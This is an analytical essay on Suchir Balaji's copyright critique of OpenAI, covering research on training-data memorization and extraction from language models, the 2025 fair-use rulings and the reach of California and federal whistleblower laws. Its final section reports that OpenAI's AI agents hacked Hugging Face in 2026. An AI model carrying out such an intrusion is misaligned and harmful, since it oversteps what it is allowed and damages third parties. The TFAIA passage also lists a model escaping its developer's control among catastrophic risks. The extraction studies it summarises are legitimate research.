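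Other outputs don't meet the definition of memorization but could still raise copyright questions. Cooper and Grimmelmann describe AI-generated pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford, England. No such picture was in the training data, so the model had not memorized one, yet the character is plainly recognizable. This supports Balaji's starting point that an output can contain an author's expression without being a copy of anything. But Cooper and Grimmelmann reject the idea that all AI output is a collage, because models also generalize from patterns across many works.

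Measured rates of verbatim memorization are far below 73%. In one study that Cooper and Grimmelmann cite, researchers estimated that a model with 6 billion parameters had memorized at least 1% of its training data. In another, which examined a billion tokens of output from one of Meta's Llama models, the rate was about 0.8%, which still came to 2.9 million different fifty-token passages.

Such figures are minimums because the usual test gives a model the start of a passage and checks whether its most likely continuation matches the original exactly, so one changed word counts as a failure. When researchers allowed for repeated random sampling, the rate for one model on a collection of emails from the energy company Enron rose from 1.3% to about 9%. Because RMI is meant to capture more than verbatim copying, low rates alone do not refute Balaji's estimate.

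AIhub's *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (2021) describes an older experiment that bears more directly on his idea that predictable output is a sign of copying. Researchers generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 to which the model gave an abnormally high probability. They found verbatim training text in 604 of these, about a third. One of their methods was to look for samples to which GPT-2 gave a much higher probability than a smaller model did, which helps to exclude text that any model would predict easily. Predictability is therefore a useful clue, but even with that precaution, the researchers found no verbatim training text in most of the samples they picked out.

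Morris and colleagues built the same kind of comparison into their definition of memorization. They estimate how many bits are needed to encode a passage with the model under study and with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language. If the first model gives a shorter encoding, the difference counts as memorization of that passage. Whatever the reference model could predict equally well counts as generalization. Balaji's formula doesn't subtract what a reference model could predict, so it also attributes a model's general command of English to its training data.

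The researchers measured how much a model can store by training small models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, models memorized individual passages until they reached this capacity, then relied increasingly on general patterns and memorized less of each passage as the dataset grew. The researchers also tried to extract training passages by giving the model the opening tokens. When the dataset was large enough and had no duplicates, they succeeded no more often than with passages the model had never seen, and they attributed the remaining successes to generalization.

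The results from Morris and colleagues do not show that large commercial models memorize little. Their biggest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and they removed duplicates very thoroughly, whereas real training data can contain many copies of a popular text. An average over a whole dataset also does not show how much of any one book a model has memorized. Conversely, Sag points out in *The Fallacy of Compression* that one memorized work does not prove that a model has memorized everything else to a similar degree. He adds that the memorization that matters for fair use is the kind that "finds its way into production."

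### How the judges treated the amount taken

The judges in the two 2025 book cases, Bartz and Kadrey, came close to Sag's position. Both companies had copied entire books, which should have counted against them on Balaji's first reading of the third factor. But both judges found that the factor favoured the company on training, because copying whole books was reasonable for a purpose they had already accepted as transformative.

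In Bartz, Alsup relied on a principle from the Google Books appeal that how much was copied matters less than how much was made available as a possible substitute. That helped Anthropic, because the authors had not alleged that any copies reached users. But Alsup counted the factor against Anthropic for the library of pirated books it kept, because it had never been entitled to those copies.

Chhabria thought the amount copied was not especially relevant in Kadrey, because a model learns more from a whole book than from half of one. The evidence also showed that even prompts designed to extract text could not get more than about fifty words of any plaintiff's book out of Llama.

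Neither judge considered whether outputs that quote none of the books might still contain information from them, which is what Balaji wanted to measure. Authors making this argument would have to show that the information was their own protected expression, and RMI cannot distinguish that from facts or other people's writing. The Times has simpler evidence in its case against OpenAI, because its examples of GPT-4's output contain long passages of its articles almost word for word.

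## Whether whistleblower law covers speech like his, and how his case is cited

The Times's lawyers wanted Balaji's files as well as examples of GPT-4's output. On 18 November 2024 they asked a federal magistrate judge to make him and three others custodians, whose documents the parties search for evidence. They had already proposed eight, including OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever and its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, according to Legal Dive, a news site for company lawyers. They wrote that Balaji would have "unique and relevant documents" supporting their claim that OpenAI had infringed copyright wilfully. The Associated Press reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer and whistleblower found dead at age 26* that lawyers for a group of book authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, also sought his records.

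Wilfulness raises the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 for each work. Whether infringement was wilful depends on what people at the company knew or believed when they copied the text, which outsiders can't see. Messages in which staff doubted that the copying was legal would have helped the Times. Balaji's recollection that he had assumed a research project could train on any data might have helped OpenAI, because an honest belief that copying is lawful counts against wilfulness.

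Later writers often call Balaji a witness in the case, which slightly overstates the filing. It was a request for his documents, and he had told the Associated Press only that he would "try to testify" in the strongest copyright cases. Hulbert's guess that the Times would have used his testimony "for color" seems right for the legal argument in Balaji's essay, because judges don't generally let witnesses tell a jury what the law means. His knowledge of the data, and of how colleagues discussed it, could have been more useful as testimony.

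### The dispute over the word "whistleblower"

Balaji publicly offered a legal opinion, in a newspaper and on his own website, based on facts that anyone could look up, and revealed nothing of that kind. Garfinkle and Schwartz report that some people therefore object to calling him a whistleblower. They contrast him with nine OpenAI insiders who had told the Times a few months earlier about alleged recklessness and deteriorating safety protocols. Balaji seems to have seen the difference. When his mother worried about the article, he told her, "it's just my opinion."

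He had also not told his parents or the friends Fortune interviewed that he planned to go public. Those friends did not remember him raising copyright at all, and the profile mentions no complaint to a manager. He may still have made one, since friends would not necessarily hear about a conversation at work, but there is no evidence that he tried to get OpenAI to change course before he left.

The law does not always require a whistleblower to reveal unknown facts, though it is reasonable to expect this in the everyday sense of the word. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a case about a bar worker who had complained of unpaid wages, the California Supreme Court held that a report of a violation can be protected even if the recipient already knows about the violation. It is less clear that a legal opinion about widely known conduct would be protected.

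Whether a whistleblower statute protects a report depends mostly on who makes it, what it is about, and who receives it. If a report meets all three tests, it is a protected disclosure, and the employer may not retaliate for it. Balaji's statements were certainly insider speech, a broader category that covers any public statement by current or former employees about their company's conduct, whether or not it is protected.

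A ban on retaliation also does little for someone the employer has not punished. Garfinkle and Schwartz report no retaliation by OpenAI, and Balaji had resigned about two months before he spoke.

### Speaker, subject and recipient

Two California laws and one federal bill dominate the debate. California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code *Section 1102.5* (2024), was the only one in force when Balaji spoke. The state's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes its text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Republican senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or AIWPA, in May 2025.

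| | Section 1102.5 | TFAIA | AIWPA (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees | Employees of frontier AI developers who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| About what | Violations of any state or federal statute or regulation | Dangers from catastrophic risk; violations of the TFAIA's transparency rules | Violations of federal law connected with AI; substantial and specific dangers; security lapses |
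| To whom | Government agencies; supervisors; colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem; public bodies holding an inquiry | The state attorney general; federal authorities; supervisors; colleagues covered by the law who can investigate or correct the problem | Regulators; law enforcement; Congress; supervisors; colleagues who can investigate or stop the misconduct |
| Does copyright count? | Yes | No | Yes |
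| Does telling the press count? | No | No | No |

Section 1102.5 and the AIWPA cover reports of copyright infringement because the Copyright Act is a federal statute. The speaker need not be right about the violation. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the AIWPA requires only good faith, but the bill's wording also requires the belief to be reasonable. Section 1102.5 similarly requires "reasonable cause." Balaji's belief would probably qualify as reasonable, since judges have disagreed about fair use in AI training.

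The TFAIA would not have helped him even if it had existed. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The list includes theft, but only theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, so it does not cover a company copying text to train a model. Balaji's known work on training data also did not obviously make him responsible for the risk of safety incidents.

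His status as a former employee is a problem under Section 1102.5 as well. The statute refers to employees, and mentions former jobs only to stop a new employer from punishing someone for a protected report made in a previous job. The AIWPA explicitly covers former employees and forbids blacklisting or harassing them.

The only AIWPA test he would fail, then, is the one on who receives the disclosure. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, conclude that the bill probably would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. If it had been law in October 2024, Balaji would have had a good claim to protection for sending his essay to a member of Congress, but not for posting it on his website. Under Section 1102.5, he could have taken his concerns to a manager while he still worked at OpenAI.

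The lists of recipients are poorly suited to copyright. Copyright owners mostly enforce their rights by suing, and the government prosecutes only some wilful infringement. Authors and publishers could therefore make the most use of a report about training data, but none of the three texts protects an employee who reports to them.

Testifying for them might not be protected either. Luskin writes that the AIWPA protects testimony in "administrative and judicial proceedings," but the bill limits this to actions by law enforcement, regulators or the Justice Department, and to investigations by Congress. A newspaper's lawsuit is none of these. Section 1102.5 protects testimony before a "public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry," but it is debatable whether that includes a trial between private parties.

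### Secrets and criticism

Bullock and Arnold, who favour the AIWPA, think its limits on who can receive disclosures are sensible, because a broader law might let disgruntled employees pass important technical secrets to competitors. Section 1102.5 likewise does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets. If Balaji had published a list of GPT-4's sources, fewer people would have disputed that he was a whistleblower, but OpenAI would have had a much stronger case against him.

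The worry about secrets hardly applies to an essay that discloses none. For someone who wants to publish an opinion like Balaji's, the more immediate danger is a contract that forbids criticism. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign such contracts or lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold note that the terms would have barred criticism indefinitely, even when it relied on public facts. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Balaji left three months later, and that promise may have protected his freedom to speak more than any statute did.

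The AIWPA would not fully close this gap. No contract could waive the rights it creates, but those rights cover only reports to officials, to Congress and within the company. It would not affect a clause against criticising an employer in a newspaper, although a court might refuse to enforce such a clause on other grounds.

The TFAIA has the same limit. It forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting to the listed recipients or from making disclosures that Section 1102.5 already protects. Two whistleblower lawyers, Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg, go further than the text when they write in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that the act forbids confidentiality agreements that would bar employees "from speaking publicly."

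### The "Right to Warn" letter and the bill in Congress

A few weeks after the news about OpenAI's exit contracts, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it protects people who report lawbreaking, and no law yet covered many of the dangers that worried them. Bullock and Arnold give a hypothetical example in which a company finds that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks, but releases it with weak safeguards and misrepresents the test results. An employee who reported this to the government might struggle to name a law the company had clearly broken.

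Balaji did not have this difficulty, because he accused OpenAI of breaking a law passed in 1976. His case and the letter therefore support different parts of the AIWPA. The letter supports protecting reports of a "substantial and specific danger" that may be legal, while Balaji's complaint fits the bill's more conventional provision on violations of federal law. California already protects current employees who report such violations, so for people with complaints like his, the bill would mainly add coverage after they leave, better remedies and a ban on waivers. An employee who won a retaliation case could get the job back, with double back pay and compensation.

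The AIWPA had not become law by early December 2026. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it, and BillTrack50 (2025), a legislation tracker, lists no later action. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, called this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Lawmakers were still arguing over other parts of the defence bill in mid-November (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*) and considering additions to it in early December (The Washington Sun, "Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls",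 December 2026).

Sayidali and colleagues support the AIWPA but want changes, two of which matter for people who have already left. The first would state explicitly that taking back equity counts as retaliation, since a company can't fire a former employee but may still control shares worth millions. The second would copy a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, under which imposing a silencing agreement is itself a violation. They cite a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. Even a rule like the SEC's would not necessarily protect opinions given to the press.

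### How advocates cite him

Balaji died in November 2024. Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025) reported in *San Francisco police officially rule OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji’s death a suicide* that in February 2025 the city's medical examiner confirmed the initial ruling of suicide, and the police closed their investigation after finding insufficient evidence of homicide. His parents, who had sued the police for their full report, dispute the finding.

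Writers who want stronger whistleblower law have since cited Balaji for several purposes. Ronickher and Rothberg write that he "blew the whistle" on OpenAI's use of copyrighted material to build ChatGPT, and they use his case to argue that the public depends on insiders when regulators do little. But OpenAI had openly said that it needed copyrighted material, and the Times had sued over it ten months before Balaji's interviews, so his case doesn't show that the public would otherwise not have known. It is better evidence that an insider can help by drawing attention to a known dispute and explaining the technology behind it.

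The two lawyers also want a federal statute because AI workers have few protections specific to their industry. This is broadly true, but Balaji is an awkward example. An OpenAI employee who took the same complaint to a government agency could already have relied on Section 1102.5, and the federal bill the lawyers recommend would not have covered what Balaji did.

Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025), in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, say that the circumstances of Balaji's death "raised concerns" about the pressure on people who challenge powerful companies. They add that fear of legal, financial and reputational consequences can deter insiders "even without direct retaliation." The general point about fear is plausible. Daren Firestone, a lawyer for whistleblowers, told Fortune that his clients commonly feel lonely and isolated, and he advises them to stay anonymous and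 use official channels. But fear did not deter Balaji from speaking, and his mother remembered him as proud of what he was doing and unafraid. The official finding also does not tie his death to his criticism of OpenAI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, is a much clearer example of financial pressure than Balaji. He risked about $1.7 million in equity by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the labour-law blog OnLabor, mentions Kokotajlo and Balaji one after the other and argues that Congress should pass the AIWPA because the TFAIA covers too few people and subjects.

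Balaji's case supports that comparison better than Gantt's brief mention suggests. The TFAIA would exclude his complaint because of its subject, and probably also because of his job, while the AIWPA would cover both the subject and the job. Gantt does not mention that neither text covers telling a newspaper. He also introduces Balaji among experts worried about "risks from advanced AI models," which makes a copyright complaint sound like a warning about AI safety.

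### OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers

A dispute in autumn 2026 raised the question of retaliation much more directly. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face, and OpenAI had then let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack for six days. Balesni had helped investigate the hack, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside researchers.

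The three say that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outsiders, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Korbak said he heard only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get IT to remove it.

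OpenAI replied that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI gave NPR an internal memo that read, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The public evidence does not show which account is right.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers." *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reproduces more cautious comments by Bullock, who said that California law protects reports to the government or within a company, but not to the press or private third parties. He knew of no law that would protect sharing information with an outside safety group, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

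For the three researchers, as for Balaji, the choice of recipient would be a serious obstacle to legal protection. But they were fired, and OpenAI accuses them of mishandling confidential information, whereas Balaji had already resigned and published only an opinion. Unlike him, they may well have been the kind of employees the TFAIA covers. California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in the same week as the firings. If one of the researchers had gone to that office with evidence of a catastrophic risk, or of a breach of the TFAIA's transparency rules, the law would probably have protected the report.
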